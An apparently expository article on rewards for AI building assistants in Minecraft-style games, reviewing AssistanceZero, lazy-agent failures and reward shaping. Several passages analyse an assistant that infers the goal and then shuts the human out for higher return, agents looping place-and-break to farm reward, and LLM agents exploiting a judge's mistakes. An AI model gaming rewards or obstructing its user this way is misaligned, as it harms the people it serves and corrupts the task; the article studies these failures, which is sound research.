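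In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Problems with Combined Individual and Team Reward*, Sheikh and Bölöni (2020) present a method that learns to maximise a team reward and individual rewards at the same time. In a task where a team of agents defends someone they escort, it performed significantly better and more stably than a direct adaptation of an existing method. The method is for problems where agents have individual tasks as well as a common one, so the individual rewards are part of what the designer wants. The wall task has only one goal, so giving extra weight to the assistant's blocks changes what the assistant aims for.

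### As a training signal in simulation

The own-action reward is easier to defend as a training reward than as an objective. Laidlaw and colleagues used it because the shared reward gave their assistant too noisy a signal, but the resulting assistant was still barely helpful. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* explains that a group generally can't have both factored rewards and unlimited *learnability* for every agent. Learnability is higher the more an agent's reward depends on its own move alone. Early in training, a designer might reasonably give up some alignment to get an assistant that does anything at all.

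In the Minecraft game, the assistant also has few ways to obstruct the human. It can move, place a block, break one or wait. It has no beam, and it can't hoard materials because the supply is unlimited. It could try to wall the human in, but it would lose points for blocks that don't belong in the blueprint, and the human could break them. Deliberate exclusion was probably not a serious risk in those experiments.

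The assistant's ignorance of the goal also discourages it from shutting the human out, since a human who can't act reveals nothing about θ, but only until the assistant has learned enough. If it watches the human place two blocks, works out the rest of the blueprint and then shuts the human out, its return is 6.08, against 3.35 if it cooperates from that point on. An assistant that is better at inferring goals can do without the human sooner, so the own-action reward becomes riskier as that ability improves.

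There is evidence that individual rewards can help a team. In *Optimal Rewards in Multiagent Teams*, Liu, Singh and colleagues look for individual reward functions that lead to better team performance than giving every agent the team reward. But rewarding each agent only for its own actions may not improve team performance. In *Locality Matters*, for example, agents that learned independently from local rewards learned quickly but settled on a worse solution than the paper's proposed cooperative method.

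Anyone who trains an assistant this way therefore has to evaluate it on something other than its training reward, and the choice of measure matters. Laidlaw and colleagues report how much of the house gets built, how much of it the assistant builds, and how many blocks the human places or breaks. An assistant that shut the human out and finished the wall alone would get a perfect score on all three. The discounted joint return would reflect the loss of half the pair's building speed, and a real participant would probably complain about being shut out.

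## Why assistants learn to do nothing

An assistant that does nothing for a whole episode may be doing the best it can, or it may have missed an easy way to help, and a designer can't tell which from its return. Waiting can be the best policy when the assistant is unsure of the goal or the human is nearly finished. Learning can also stall because doing nothing earns more reward than the random building an untrained assistant starts with. When one partner is capable, the weaker one's practice can lower the reward, so the weaker one stops trying. A designer has to know which of these has happened before changing the reward, because an added incentive to act would make an assistant worse if it was right to wait.

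### When waiting is the best policy

Suppose the wall has n blocks missing, and the assistant places one block and then stands idle. If the block is correct, the assistant earns a point now, but the human has one fewer block to place and loses a point n − 1 steps later, so the shared return rises by 1 − γⁿ⁻¹. If the block is wrong, the assistant loses a point now and the human regains it by removing the block, but the job takes one more action, so the shared return falls by 1 − γⁿ. With γ at 0.95, the changes in return are as follows, counted from the step on which the assistant acts.

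| Blocks missing | Gain if right | Loss if wrong | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 52% |
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 55% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 66% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.05 | never worth it |

An assistant should therefore become more cautious as the wall nears completion. When only one block is missing, the human is about to place it, and the assistant can only get in the way or make a mess.

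An assistant can also have good reason to stay idle when it learns slowly which blueprint the human is building. Suppose it gives the true blueprint a probability of 10%, and each block the human places is twice as likely under that blueprint as under the others. The probability rises to 18%, 31%, 47% and then 64%, so the assistant should not place blocks that only this blueprint contains until the human has placed four blocks, which leaves only six to help with.

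A small penalty for acting can make doing nothing the best policy, even for an assistant that knows the blueprint. If the designer subtracts a fixed amount for every block the assistant places, perhaps to account for electricity or wear, any penalty above 0.37 has this effect under the shared reward. Under the own-action reward, the penalty would have to exceed 1.

### How the human can end the wait

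Uncertainty about the goal alone doesn't justify waiting, because some actions are right under every goal. In the two-shape example of *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, the robot can't tell from the human's first block which shape the human is building, because both shapes begin with it. But both shapes also contain a block above it and a block beside it, so the robot can safely place either one.

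The difficulty comes a step later, when the human puts the third block at the side. A robot that doesn't expect signals and had a prior probability of 0.3 for A still gives B a probability of 0.54. The robot in the paper can't wait, so it completes B.

With that option added, waiting becomes better than guessing. If the robot waits, the human places the last block on the next step, and the two steps are worth 1 + 0.95 = 1.95. If the robot completes B and is right, the pair gets 2. If it is wrong, its −1 cancels the human's +1, and the human must then remove the block and place another, for a return of 1.85. At a probability of 0.54, guessing is worth 1.93 on average, compared with 1.95 for waiting. The robot needs to be 66% sure before guessing is worthwhile, as in the table.

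This result depends on who repairs the mistake. If the robot places the correct block as soon as the human removes the wrong one, a wrong guess still yields 1.9, and the threshold drops to 50%. With only two possibilities, one of them is always at least 50% likely, so the robot loses nothing by guessing. With three equally likely positions for the last block, the best guess is right only a third of the time, so the robot should wait whoever repairs the mistake.

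A human who chooses informative moves can make waiting unnecessary. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* gives a formula for how much a robot can learn from a human who acts as if alone and makes no mistakes. If k moves are equally good for the true goal and m are equally good for its only rival, a move that suits both raises a prior b to

mb / (mb + k(1 − b)).

When m equals k, the move leaves the belief where it was. When m is larger the belief rises, but it never reaches 1.

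A robot that expects signals avoids this limit because it interprets a block at the side as a sign of A. It can then finish the right shape at once, for a return of 2. Signalling does not lower the return, since a human who wants B does equally well by putting the block on top. The paper proves that a single round of such reasoning yields an optimal pair of policies whenever every goal has best moves that no other goal shares and using them does not lower the return.

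The proof holds in the limit of perfectly rational players, but a real person might put the block at the side without thinking about the robot. The paper also leaves out odd moves, such as placing a block far from the others, and notes that a robot that saw one would typically lose confidence and choose not to act. Doing nothing is a sensible fallback in that case, since the robot's model can't explain what the human did.

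### How learning gets stuck

An assistant can also remain idle when a better, fairly simple policy exists. Suppose the human's first block raises the probability that a certain spot belongs to the wall from 50% to 90%. An assistant that waits for this clue and then fills the spot adds about 0.25 to the shared return. To learn this policy, it has to start reading the clue and start placing blocks, but neither change raises the return on its own. Reading the clue without placing blocks adds nothing, and placing blocks without reading the clue lowers the return slightly on average.

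An untrained assistant also starts with much less than a 50% chance of placing a block correctly. If it can reach 50 spots and only ten belong to the wall, a random first block is right one time in five and lowers the shared return by 0.25 on average. Doing nothing does not lower the return, so training pushes the assistant towards doing nothing.

Once the assistant rarely places blocks, it learns little about when to place them. Many learning algorithms adjust the probability q of an action in proportion to q(1 − q) times the action's advantage over the alternative. At q = 0.5 the factor is 0.25, and at q = 0.01 it is about 0.01. If an assistant builds on only one step in a hundred, its probability of building will rise about 25 times more slowly than at q = 0.5, even when building has the same advantage. Laidlaw and colleagues give a similar explanation for the near-idle assistant that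 PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, produced in their Minecraft game. In their account, early placements and removals were mostly wrong, and the shared reward was too noisy for the assistant to learn when they were right.

The own-action reward doesn't remove this trap. A random first block now loses 0.6 points on average instead of 0.25, so the early push towards idleness is stronger. The confidence needed for a first block only falls from 52% to 50%, so the assistant isn't much more willing to act. The signal is clearer, though. A correct block and a wrong one differ by 2 points under the own-action reward, compared with 0.77 under the shared reward, where the assistant has to detect that difference in a return that also contains about 8 points from the human.

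Those 8 points do harm only because they vary with the goal and with the human. Suppose walls have between five and fifteen blocks, with all lengths equally likely, and the assistant doesn't know the length. A human working alone then earns between 4.52 and 10.73 points, with a standard deviation of about 2.

Now suppose the assistant has learned to guess a first block correctly 60% of the time. That skill is worth about 0.06 per episode under the shared reward. A designer who compared whole-episode returns for guessing and idling would need about 9,000 episodes of each for the average difference to reach twice its standard error. Under the own-action reward, the skill is worth 0.20 and an idle assistant always scores 0, so about 100 episodes of guessing are enough.

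Practical algorithms do better than this comparison suggests because they usually subtract a prediction of the return, which removes the part of the human's score that the assistant can predict. But the assistant can't predict the part that depends on the hidden blueprint, and that part is much larger for a large house than for a wall.

### Activity that leaves nothing behind

Idleness can be hard to spot when the assistant keeps moving. Suppose it places a correct block, breaks it on the next step, places it again and carries on like this for ever, in a corner where the human never works. Its own actions earn

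1 − γ + γ² − γ³ + … = 1/(1 + γ),

which is about 0.51 when γ is 0.95. That is more than the 0 it would get for standing still and less than the 1 it would get for leaving the block in place.

The designer's scoring rule penalizes the loop, but the assistant may be slow to learn to stop. Stopping for good after placing the block avoids a loss of 0.51, while pausing for one step and then resuming the loop gains less than 0.03. A learning algorithm that tries small changes to a policy will mostly encounter the smaller difference. Raising γ shrinks that difference further, because replacing a broken block then recovers almost all of the point lost by breaking it.

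The wall calculation shows that learning could plausibly settle into a loop of placing and breaking blocks, but it doesn't prove that any trained assistant fell into one for this reason. It also gives designers a reason to measure the lasting change an assistant makes, since a count of blocks placed would rank the looping assistant above a useful one.

### The lazy agent problem

The idea that one team member may stop contributing appeared in earlier research on training several agents together. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) called this the "lazy agent" problem in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*. They trained pairs of agents that received only a team reward. When a single learner controlled both agents, it sometimes found a useful policy for one and left the other inactive, because the second agent's exploration interfered with the first and lowered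 the team's score.

They illustrate this with football. If one player has become the better scorer, the team usually does worse when the weaker player shoots. The weaker player learns to avoid shooting, and so never improves.

Training the two agents separately on the team reward caused a different problem. Each agent saw only a small area around it, so it often received points for things its partner had done out of sight. Sunehag and colleagues call these spurious rewards because an agent may connect them with what it was doing at the time.

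Sunehag and colleagues tested these problems in small maze games. In one, called Fetch, the players collected items at one end of a map and carried them back to the other. The team earned 3 points for a pick-up and 5 for a delivery. The best plan was for the players to alternate, with one returning while the other went out, which is difficult when they share a single narrow corridor. The researchers ran every method ten times on each of seven tasks, for 50,000 episodes a run.

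Their own method estimates the team's future reward as the sum of two parts, one for each agent, based on what that agent has seen and done. The learning program adjusts both parts until the sum predicts the team reward, without data on which agent earned which reward. After training in Fetch, each agent's part rose before that agent's pick-ups and deliveries. Teams trained this way did much better than those trained by a single learner or by two separate ones.

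Even so, the lazy agent reappeared in the version of Fetch with one corridor. It disappeared when both players used the same network, with a label to identify each player. A shared network prevents one player from becoming skilled while the other remains useless, because whatever one learns is available to both. An assistant can't use this fix because it doesn't share a network with the human or know what the human knows.

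*A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes lazy agents from free riders, though researchers often describe laziness as free riding. It treats lazy agents as a failure of credit assignment in teams with one common reward, although the word "lazy" suggests a wish to avoid work. Free riders occur in games where each player has its own reward and can benefit from a public good without contributing to it.

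By that distinction, an assistant trained on the shared reward is not a free rider, because it has no separate reward to gain by letting the human build. The points the human earns while the assistant stands still don't favour standing still either, since on average the human would earn as many if the assistant walked in circles. But those points add noise, which makes it harder for the assistant to learn that building would have been better.

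In the football example, a partner who already does the job better holds back the weaker player's learning, even though the weaker player knows the goal perfectly well. Most assistants also begin as the weaker player, because they train beside a human model that can build from the first episode. When the pair builds the wall, standing in the human's way for one step sets the pair back as much as placing a wrong block. An assistant that moves at random will get in the way now and then, and the easiest way for it to avoid this is to learn to keep still.

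In these experiments, the whole team is often rewarded for work that only some of its agents did. Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2023), in *Discovering Causality for Efficient Cooperation in Multi-Agent Environments*, use a game in which four agents chase two prey, and any two can make a capture together. All four then receive 5 points, even those far from the capture. Pina and colleagues argue that agents become lazy because they can't tell whether they caused the reward, and they report better teamwork when only agents that had a prey in view just before the capture received the reward.

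### Lazy agents among language models

The same behaviour has appeared in teams of language models that take turns instead of acting at once. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies an existing training system called ReMA, which has two agents. The planner breaks a mathematics problem into steps and checks progress, and the reasoner is supposed to do the calculations. Both use the same underlying model with different instructions. The only reward depends on the final answer and counts equally for every turn.

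After training, the reasoner often returned a blank or copied the planner. In one example, the problem was to count the arrangements of the letters in "ELLIPSE". The planner did the calculation itself, noticed the repeated L but not the repeated E, and got 2,520. The reasoner returned a blank. The planner then declared the work finished, and the reasoner gave 2,520 as the answer, although the correct number is 1,260. A reasoner that had done its own count might have caught the mistake.

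To measure laziness, Zhang and colleagues blocked the model's attention to everything an agent had written in one turn and checked how much this changed the model's predictions for the next turn. A small change meant the turn had little influence. Before training, both agents had substantial influence. During training with ReMA, the reasoner's influence rose slightly, then fell close to zero, while the planner's grew.

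A reasoner that carefully checks a correct plan and agrees with it may change nothing in the next turn, so by this measure it would look as lazy as one that hadn't checked. The diagnosis is convincing here only because of the blank replies.

Zhang and colleagues trace part of the problem to how the training algorithm weights turns, rather than to the shared reward. The algorithm divides each turn's contribution by the number of turns in the exchange. If a two-turn exchange and a four-turn exchange both reach the right answer, each turn of the shorter one gets twice the weight, other things being equal. Exchanges with a lazy reasoner were shorter in the first 20 training steps, so the algorithm gave extra reinforcement to those that succeeded.

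The paper adds that the rule also favours short exchanges among failures, by penalizing them less. But its own inequality implies that the rule penalizes short failed exchanges more, because it gives them a larger weight. The bias should therefore encourage laziness mainly on problems that the planner can solve alone.

Telling the agents not to give trivial replies helped a little. On a set of 500 problems, the untrained pair scored 75.0%, the trained pair 74.4%, and the trained pair with the new instructions 75.6%, a difference of at most six problems. The full remedy stopped dividing by the number of turns, gave credit to turns that influenced the next one, and rewarded the reasoner for discarding its earlier work when doing so made a correct answer more likely.

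| Average score on seven mathematics benchmarks | 7-billion-parameter model | 14-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, trained | 55.1 | 58.1 |
| Two agents, untrained | 50.2 | 55.4 |
| Two agents, trained with ReMA | 52.0 | 57.2 |
| Two agents, trained with the remedy | 58.4 | 62.5 |

With ReMA, the trained two-agent system did worse than a single agent, but with the remedy it did better. On one set of olympiad problems, the smaller model scored 52.3% with the full remedy. Restoring the division by turns lowered the score to 47.9%, and removing the credit for influence lowered it to 45.3%. Both parts of the remedy therefore seem to improve accuracy, although these scores don't measure laziness directly.

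When each turn was rewarded for its quality as judged by another model, training collapsed after about 30 steps. Zhang and colleagues attribute the collapse to the agents exploiting the judge's mistakes.

This study shows that an agent can stop contributing when it knows the task, acts in turn and has a partner that depends on its replies. It does not cover idleness caused by uncertainty over what someone wants, because both agents could read the problem and neither was helping a person with a hidden goal.

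Larger teams make the problem harder. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists free riding under a shared reward as an open problem, because agents that say almost nothing receive the same credit as the rest. It also warns that a single team reward after 1,000 to 10,000 steps can be too weak a signal for any one decision.

Estimating what would have happened without a given contribution would address this directly, but *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) notes that the simple method takes too much computation for long texts. Decisions not to act are especially hard to assess. When a coordinating model chooses not to start a helper, the helper produces no work, so the training data contain nothing to compare the decision with.

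## What the Minecraft building experiments found

The wall example shows what each reward favours, but not how an assistant trained on it will behave. The closest evidence comes from the Minecraft Building Assistance Game, where Laidlaw and colleagues trained assistants on each of the two rewards. With a standard algorithm, assistants trained on the shared reward gave almost no help, and those trained on the own-action reward gave slightly more. Assistants trained on the shared reward with a new algorithm gave far more help than either.

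### The game

The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each holding air or one of nine kinds of block. At each step, a player can wait, move one space in any of six directions, place a block or break one. Laidlaw and colleagues count more than 20,000 possible actions, although players can only reach nearby blocks and most actions are impossible at any given step.

The blueprints come from CraftAssist, an earlier project that asked people to build any house they liked. Laidlaw and colleagues shrank some of the larger houses to fit the grid, and kept separate sets for training and testing. A blueprint θ gives the contents of every location, so there are over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier assistance games. Few of those arrangements look like a house, which makes the goal easier to guess. If the human has laid two rows of stone, the next row is probably stone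 too. Some jobs, such as digging a foundation, require hardly any knowledge of the blueprint, while placing the final decorations requires a lot.

The scoring is the same as for the wall. The paper's formula subtracts the two edit distances in the wrong order, which would reverse the signs, but the text beside it makes the intended meaning clear.

Another inconsistency could affect the results. An appendix lists a reward of 0 for putting the wrong kind of block in a spot that should hold some block. Based on the edit distance, the reward should be −1, because someone has to break the block before placing the right one. In the released code, *Minecraft Building Assistance Game*, some folder names contain "place_wrong_reward_-1", which suggests the researchers could vary this value. A reward of −1 would do more than a reward of 0 to discourage an untrained assistant from guessing.

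### Four attempts with PPO

PPO repeatedly plays episodes with the current policy and then makes actions more likely if they led to higher returns than expected. It easily built a house when it could see the blueprint, so placing blocks was not the difficulty.

Laidlaw and colleagues trained each assistant alongside a model that imitated recorded human players, then tested each pair on 1,000 episodes with new houses. They made three changes to the training, keeping each one when they added the next.

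| Assistant | House finished | Human actions | Built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (human model alone) | 70.8% ± 1.0 | 200 ± 3 | – |
| Shared reward, network with memory | 71.6% ± 1.0 | 203 ± 3 | 0.0% ± 0.8 |
| Memory removed | 72.4% ± 0.9 | 200 ± 3 | 2.2% ± 0.7 |
| Own-action reward | 74.0% ± 0.9 | 200 ± 3 | 3.5% ± 0.7 |
| Block-placing loss added | 74.1% ± 0.9 | 191 ± 3 | 7.2% ± 1.0 |

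Human actions are the blocks that the human model places or breaks. The last column must be a net figure, since some assistants in the appendix have negative scores, so an assistant that places a block and then breaks it gets no credit.

Removing the network's memory helped slightly, which surprised the researchers because the assistant has to infer the goal from what the human has done. A network without memory still gets some of that information, since its input marks which player last changed each location.

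The *block-placing loss* is an extra training term, separate from the reward. It applies when the assistant places a block where the blueprint has one, and it compares the kind placed with the kind that belongs there. If the policy gives the correct kind a probability of 0.1, the loss is −ln 0.1, or about 2.3. At a probability of 0.5, it is about 0.7. Training lowers this loss while raising the return, so the assistant learns even from placing a block of the wrong kind. The loss doesn't help the assistant learn which spots should stay empty.

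Its weight fell steadily from 1 to 0 over the first 2 million of about 4.9 million steps, so for most of training the assistant learned from the own-action reward without this extra help.

Laidlaw and colleagues blame PPO's failure on the noisy reward and on having to learn to predict the goal and act on the prediction at the same time. They say that without the own-action reward, their PPO assistants either waited and moved around or kept placing and breaking the same block. The best of the four saved the human model only nine actions out of 200.

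### How much the own-action reward contributed

The own-action reward may not have raised the assistant's share. The table seems to show an increase from 2.2% to 3.5%, but an appendix reports a share of 0.0% ± 0.0 for an assistant with apparently the same settings, trained on the own-action reward without memory or the block-placing loss. The zero margin suggests that this assistant built practically nothing in any episode.

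The paper doesn't explain the difference. It may come from chance variation between two training runs, or from a difference in settings that the tables don't show. If chance in training can move the result by 3.5 points, a gain of 1.3 points in the main table is weak evidence.

The appendix also includes pairs of assistants that differ only in the reward. These are the pairs without memory, and in some of them, both assistants also had to predict the blueprint.

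| Other training terms | Shared reward | Own-action reward |
|---|---|---|
| Block-placing loss | 0.3% ± 0.3 | 7.2% ± 1.0 |
| Goal prediction | −1.0% ± 0.9 | 0.6% ± 0.9 |
| Both | −3.0% ± 0.9 | 2.8% ± 1.0 |
| Both, without training the return estimate | −1.6% ± 0.8 | −0.0% ± 1.3 |
| Both, without the bonus for varied actions | −2.6% ± 0.8 | −14.4% ± 1.6 |

There are ten such pairs, including the assistants with memory. The own-action reward did better in seven, worse in two and the same in one, though several of the differences are tiny. Every matching pair in the appendix has at least one of the extra terms, so only the main table shows the effect of the reward change by itself.

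The block-placing loss had almost no effect under the shared reward, and in the appendix the own-action reward had no effect without an extra term. Together they produced 7.2%, so it is reasonable to credit the combination, but the experiments don't establish that changing the reward alone stops the assistant from being idle. The wall calculations give a reason to doubt that it would, since an untrained assistant's random guesses lose more under the own-action reward than under the shared one.

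### How AssistanceZero plans

AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero's search requires knowing what position each move leads to and how good that position is. In an assistance game, both depend on the hidden goal, because the goal affects what the human does next and which blocks are correct.

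Laidlaw and colleagues therefore gave their network four outputs, or *heads*. From the history of states and actions, they predict:

- which action the assistant should take;
- the return from this point on;
- the goal, as a probability for each kind of block at each location;
- the human's next action.

The algorithm then uses *Monte Carlo tree search*, which simulates possible futures and runs more simulations of the promising ones. Each simulation starts from the present and works as follows.

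1. The search picks an assistant action that has a high estimated value, or that the network recommends and the search has rarely tried.
2. It draws a human action from the predicted probabilities.
3. It uses the rules of the game to work out the next state, and the goal prediction to estimate the reward.
4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a history that it hasn't examined before, where the network estimates the remaining return.
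5. It uses the result to update the value of every assistant action along the way.

The assistant tends to choose the actions that the search tried most often. During training, the search ran 100 simulations per decision. The network then learned to recommend the most frequently tried actions and to predict the return, the true blueprint and the human's actual actions. Training used the blueprint to correct the network's predictions, but the finished assistant sees only the history.

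The return in this procedure is still the sum of the shared reward. AssistanceZero changes how the assistant learns and leaves its objective alone.

The goal predictor tended to fit the most recent houses too closely. To prevent this, the researchers penalized predictions that moved far from those the network had made when it first played an episode. Without the penalty, the assistant's share of the house fell from 25.2% ± 4.6 to 18.1% ± 5.1, a difference that could be partly chance. Removing the network's memory cut the share to −0.6% ± 5.2, so memory was essential here even though it had not helped PPO.

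### Why the search uses two beliefs

The search values the human's action using the assistant's belief after that action, and values the assistant's action using its belief before the human acts.

Suppose the door is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and blocks belong on the side without the door. The human places a block on the correct side nine times in ten. A correct block is worth +1 and a wrong one −1, so the human's block is worth 0.8 on average.

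Before the human acts, a block on either side has a 50% chance of being correct, so an estimate based on that belief would value the human's block at 0. After the human acts, the chosen side has a 90% chance of being correct, which gives the right value of 0.8. If the search used the earlier belief, it would count no loss when the assistant delayed the human, the same fault as in the own-action reward.

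The earlier belief is better for the assistant's own block. Both players act at the same moment, so the assistant's choice can't depend on what the human is about to reveal. A block on the left is worth 0 on average. If the search used the later belief, it would value that block at +0.8 in half of the simulations and −0.8 in the other half, depending on which human action it drew. Those values still average 0, but the mean over 20 simulations would typically be off by about 0.18, and using the earlier belief removes this noise.

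The two methods agree exactly only if the predictions of the human's action and of the goal are consistent with each other. A trained network's predictions will be approximately consistent at best.

### The results with AssistanceZero

Working with the same human model, the AssistanceZero assistant built 27.0% ± 1.5 of the house. The human model placed or broke 158 ± 3 blocks, compared with 200 ± 3 alone, and the finished share of the house rose from 70.8% to 79.8% ± 0.9. If the assistant built 27 percentage points of that total, the human model built about 53, which is 18 fewer than it built alone. So roughly two thirds of the assistant's contribution replaced work the human model would have done, and the rest completed parts of the house that would have stayed unfinished.

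The search helped the assistant during training and didn't give it an unfair advantage over PPO afterward. When the researchers turned the search off in testing and took actions straight from the network, the assistant built 27.3% ± 1.3, and the human model again needed 158 actions.

AssistanceZero trained for about 8.2 million steps of play against PPO's 4.9 million, which may explain part of the gap between them. It also learned from the true blueprints, which the main PPO assistants didn't do in the same way. This is a less convincing explanation, because PPO assistants that also learned to predict the goal built 2.8% at most.

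The result shows that an assistant can learn to help substantially from the shared reward in this game, so PPO's failure isn't a reason to abandon that reward as the objective. But the paper includes no AssistanceZero assistant trained on the own-action reward, so it doesn't show whether switching to that reward would improve the assistant or lead it to take work away from the human.

### Choosing a human model

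To develop and test their human models, Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses in 18 episodes. In half of them, an experienced player helped without seeing the blueprint, and the two could communicate only through their actions in the game.

The researchers compared eight human models. Two were trained with PPO and AlphaZero to maximise reward. Three imitated different parts of the recordings. The last three used piKL, a method that starts from an imitation model and searches for actions that a person is likely to take and that are good for the task. The researchers then trained an AssistanceZero assistant with each model as its partner.

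The table shows four of the models beside real players. Its last column gives the median number of human actions across tests with all eight models, taken from a chart by Laidlaw and colleagues. Without an assistant, the median was 241.

| Human model | Finished alone in 5 minutes | Finished alone in 20 minutes | Human actions with the resulting assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 96% | 100% | 227 |
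| AlphaZero | 97% | 100% | 212 |
| Imitation, all recordings | 17% | 71% | 201 |
| piKL, all recordings | 44% | 91% | 182 |
| Real players | 42% | 95% | – |

The reward-maximising models built much faster than people and were bad at predicting what people would do. The imitation models predicted individual actions best but fell behind when building a whole house, probably because small errors accumulated. piKL predicted actions nearly as well as the imitation models and built about as fast as a person.

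The choice of human model changed the median by 45 actions, while the PPO changes together saved the human model 12 actions. The figures come from different tests and aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that a designer who has chosen the shared reward may still gain a lot from a better human model.

The assistants did not help every partner. In testing, the PPO human model took 389 actions alone and between 401 and 537 with an assistant, depending on which of the eight it was paired with. That model finishes most of a house within three minutes, which leaves an assistant little time to work out the goal.

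Another limitation of the piKL models was that they planned as if the assistant would do nothing, so they never left a job for it on purpose. Real players can leave jobs for the assistant. In a video that Laidlaw and colleagues published, the human starts a roof and then works on another part of the house while the assistant continues the roof.

### Comparison with imitation and with real players

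Many assistants learn by imitation instead of from a reward for the finished task. Laidlaw and colleagues built two such assistants for Minecraft. For the *pretraining* assistant, they generated 10,000 episodes of an imitation model building houses and trained a network to predict the next action without seeing the blueprints, much as a code-completion tool predicts the next line. For the *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) assistant, they trained that network further to copy the experienced player who had helped in the recordings.

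With the piKL human model, which finished 90.0% ± 0.8 of the house alone in 245 ± 4 actions, the results were:

| Assistant | House finished | Human actions | Built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 89.8% ± 0.7 | 240 ± 4 | 2.3% ± 0.5 |
| SFT | 90.4% ± 0.7 | 241 ± 4 | 2.9% ± 0.3 |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% ± 2.4 | 179 ± 11 | 26.0% ± 3.3 |

The researchers tuned the SFT assistant thoroughly, trying 540 combinations of settings. But it had only nine episodes of a human helper to learn from, and more recordings might have made it much better. The researchers left out full RLHF, partly because annotators would struggle to judge single actions. More than half of an assistant's actions are usually movements, and it's hard to tell whether a step left was more helpful than a step up.

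Sixteen people then took part in a study. Each built a house alone for practice, then built the same house four more times: alone, with the SFT assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an experienced human player. The order varied between participants to balance out the effect of practice, and they did not know which assistant they had. Afterwards they rated each assistant's helpfulness from 1 to 5.

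| Assistant | Average rating, with 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|
| SFT | 1.7 ± 0.3 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 ± 0.4 |
| Experienced human player | 4.0 ± 0.5 |

Participants placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone (p < 0.05 in a one-sided test). They were impressed that it learned from corrections.

The study is small, but it found that an assistant trained only with a human model still helped real people, which the simulations can't test. A rating of 3.1 leaves plenty of room for improvement. The study does not directly test the own-action reward, because no participant played with an assistant trained on it.

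### What the experiments leave open

All of these results come from one game, with unlimited blocks and a training program that knew every blueprint.

Laidlaw and colleagues do not report measuring whether the own-action reward led an assistant to obstruct the human. Their best PPO assistant built only 7.2% of the house, so it could hardly have taken over the job. The assistant with a share of −14.4% did cause damage, as the finished part of the house fell to 62.4% and the human model needed 206 actions. But its net contribution was negative, so it had probably failed to learn rather than found a way to gain reward by obstructing the human.

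No independent replication was known by October 2026. The nearest follow-up is BlockAssist, a Minecraft assistant from Gensyn, a company that runs a network for training AI models. Gensyn's *Introducing BlockAssist* describes it as following the AssistanceZero setup, with new training after each episode that a user records, but doesn't measure how much it helped. The company has since withdrawn it, according to Gensyn's *Getting Started*. In the documentation for a later coding assistant, Gensyn describes BlockAssist as learning by mimicking users, which would make it a poor test of the shared reward.

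*MindZero* (2026) studies part of the problem in a smaller setting. In one construction task, a human wants to bring together two blocks of particular colours, and a helper has to work out which ones. The paper measures how much faster the human finishes with help. A helper saves little time if it waits too long, and can lose a lot if it commits too early to the wrong goal. This measure therefore tests the timing of help more directly than the share of a house built does, but it doesn't settle which reward to train on.

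The disagreement between 3.5% and 0.0% for the own-action reward is a good starting point for a replication. The released code is supposed to cover every experiment in the paper, but its instructions include training commands only for AssistanceZero and the imitation assistants, not for the PPO assistants. Anyone repeating the comparison would have to reconstruct the PPO runs from the code and the published settings, and should train each version several times to see how much the results vary.

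## Changes of reward that get an assistant to act

The own-action reward and the block-placing loss are two of many ways to get idle agents to act, most of which predate the Minecraft experiments. Some add a term to the reward, others change how the learning algorithm uses the reward, and one changes what happens when help is wrong. They need different information, and several change which policy is best under the shared reward.

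### A penalty for doing nothing

The simplest remedy is to penalize the assistant for idling, which requires only a count of idle steps. Suppose the assistant trains on the own-action reward and loses 0.2 on every step when it neither places nor removes a block. Placing a block that is right with probability p gives an average reward of 2p − 1, which is better than −0.2 whenever p is above 0.4. The assistant will therefore place blocks that are probably wrong, those with p between 0.4 and 0.5. In general, a penalty of c lowers the threshold for placing a block from 0.5 to (1 − c)/2.

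The same penalty has a larger effect under the shared reward. With ten blocks missing, a correct first block adds 0.37 to the reward and a wrong one subtracts 0.40. If the penalty applies throughout an episode of fixed length, a single guess that avoids it once is worth making at 26% confidence, compared with 52% without the penalty. With two blocks missing, a wrong block subtracts only 0.10, which is less than the penalty, so placing a block the assistant knows is wrong is better than waiting.

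The penalty for standing still may still be too small to get learning started. An untrained assistant whose random blocks are right one time in five loses an average of 0.6 per block under the own-action reward, so random building earns more than standing still only if the penalty exceeds 0.6. With a penalty of 0.6, a trained assistant would place any block with more than a 20% chance of being right.

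The assistant can also avoid the penalty for waiting without helping anyone. Waiting two steps for a clue reduces its reward by 0.2 + 0.19 = 0.39, but placing a wrong block and removing it reduces its reward by only 0.05. If the penalty applied only to the explicit action of waiting, an assistant in Minecraft could avoid it by walking back and forth.

Laidlaw and colleagues used a penalty of 0.2 for waiting when they trained the AlphaZero human model, which learned to build alone with the blueprint in view. That model has no reason to wait for information, so the penalty is much less likely to teach it the wrong behavior. The researchers also ended its training episodes after 100 steps without new progress. That rule wouldn't detect an idle assistant, because the human's progress would keep the episode going. They list no idle penalty in their settings for AssistanceZero.

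### Extra rewards that cancel out

*Reward shaping* means adding rewards for intermediate progress, so that a learner gets feedback before it finishes the task. In a well-known early case, a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle towards a goal rode in a loop instead, repeatedly collecting the extra reward.

A bonus for placing correct blocks can have the same result. Suppose the bonus is 0.5 per block. Once the wall is finished, the assistant can remove a block and, if the human leaves the gap alone, put the block back. It loses 1 for the removal and gains 0.95 × 1.5 for the replacement, a net gain of 0.425 each time. Any bonus above about 0.05 gives a net gain.

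Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of extra reward that avoids this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, and adds

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

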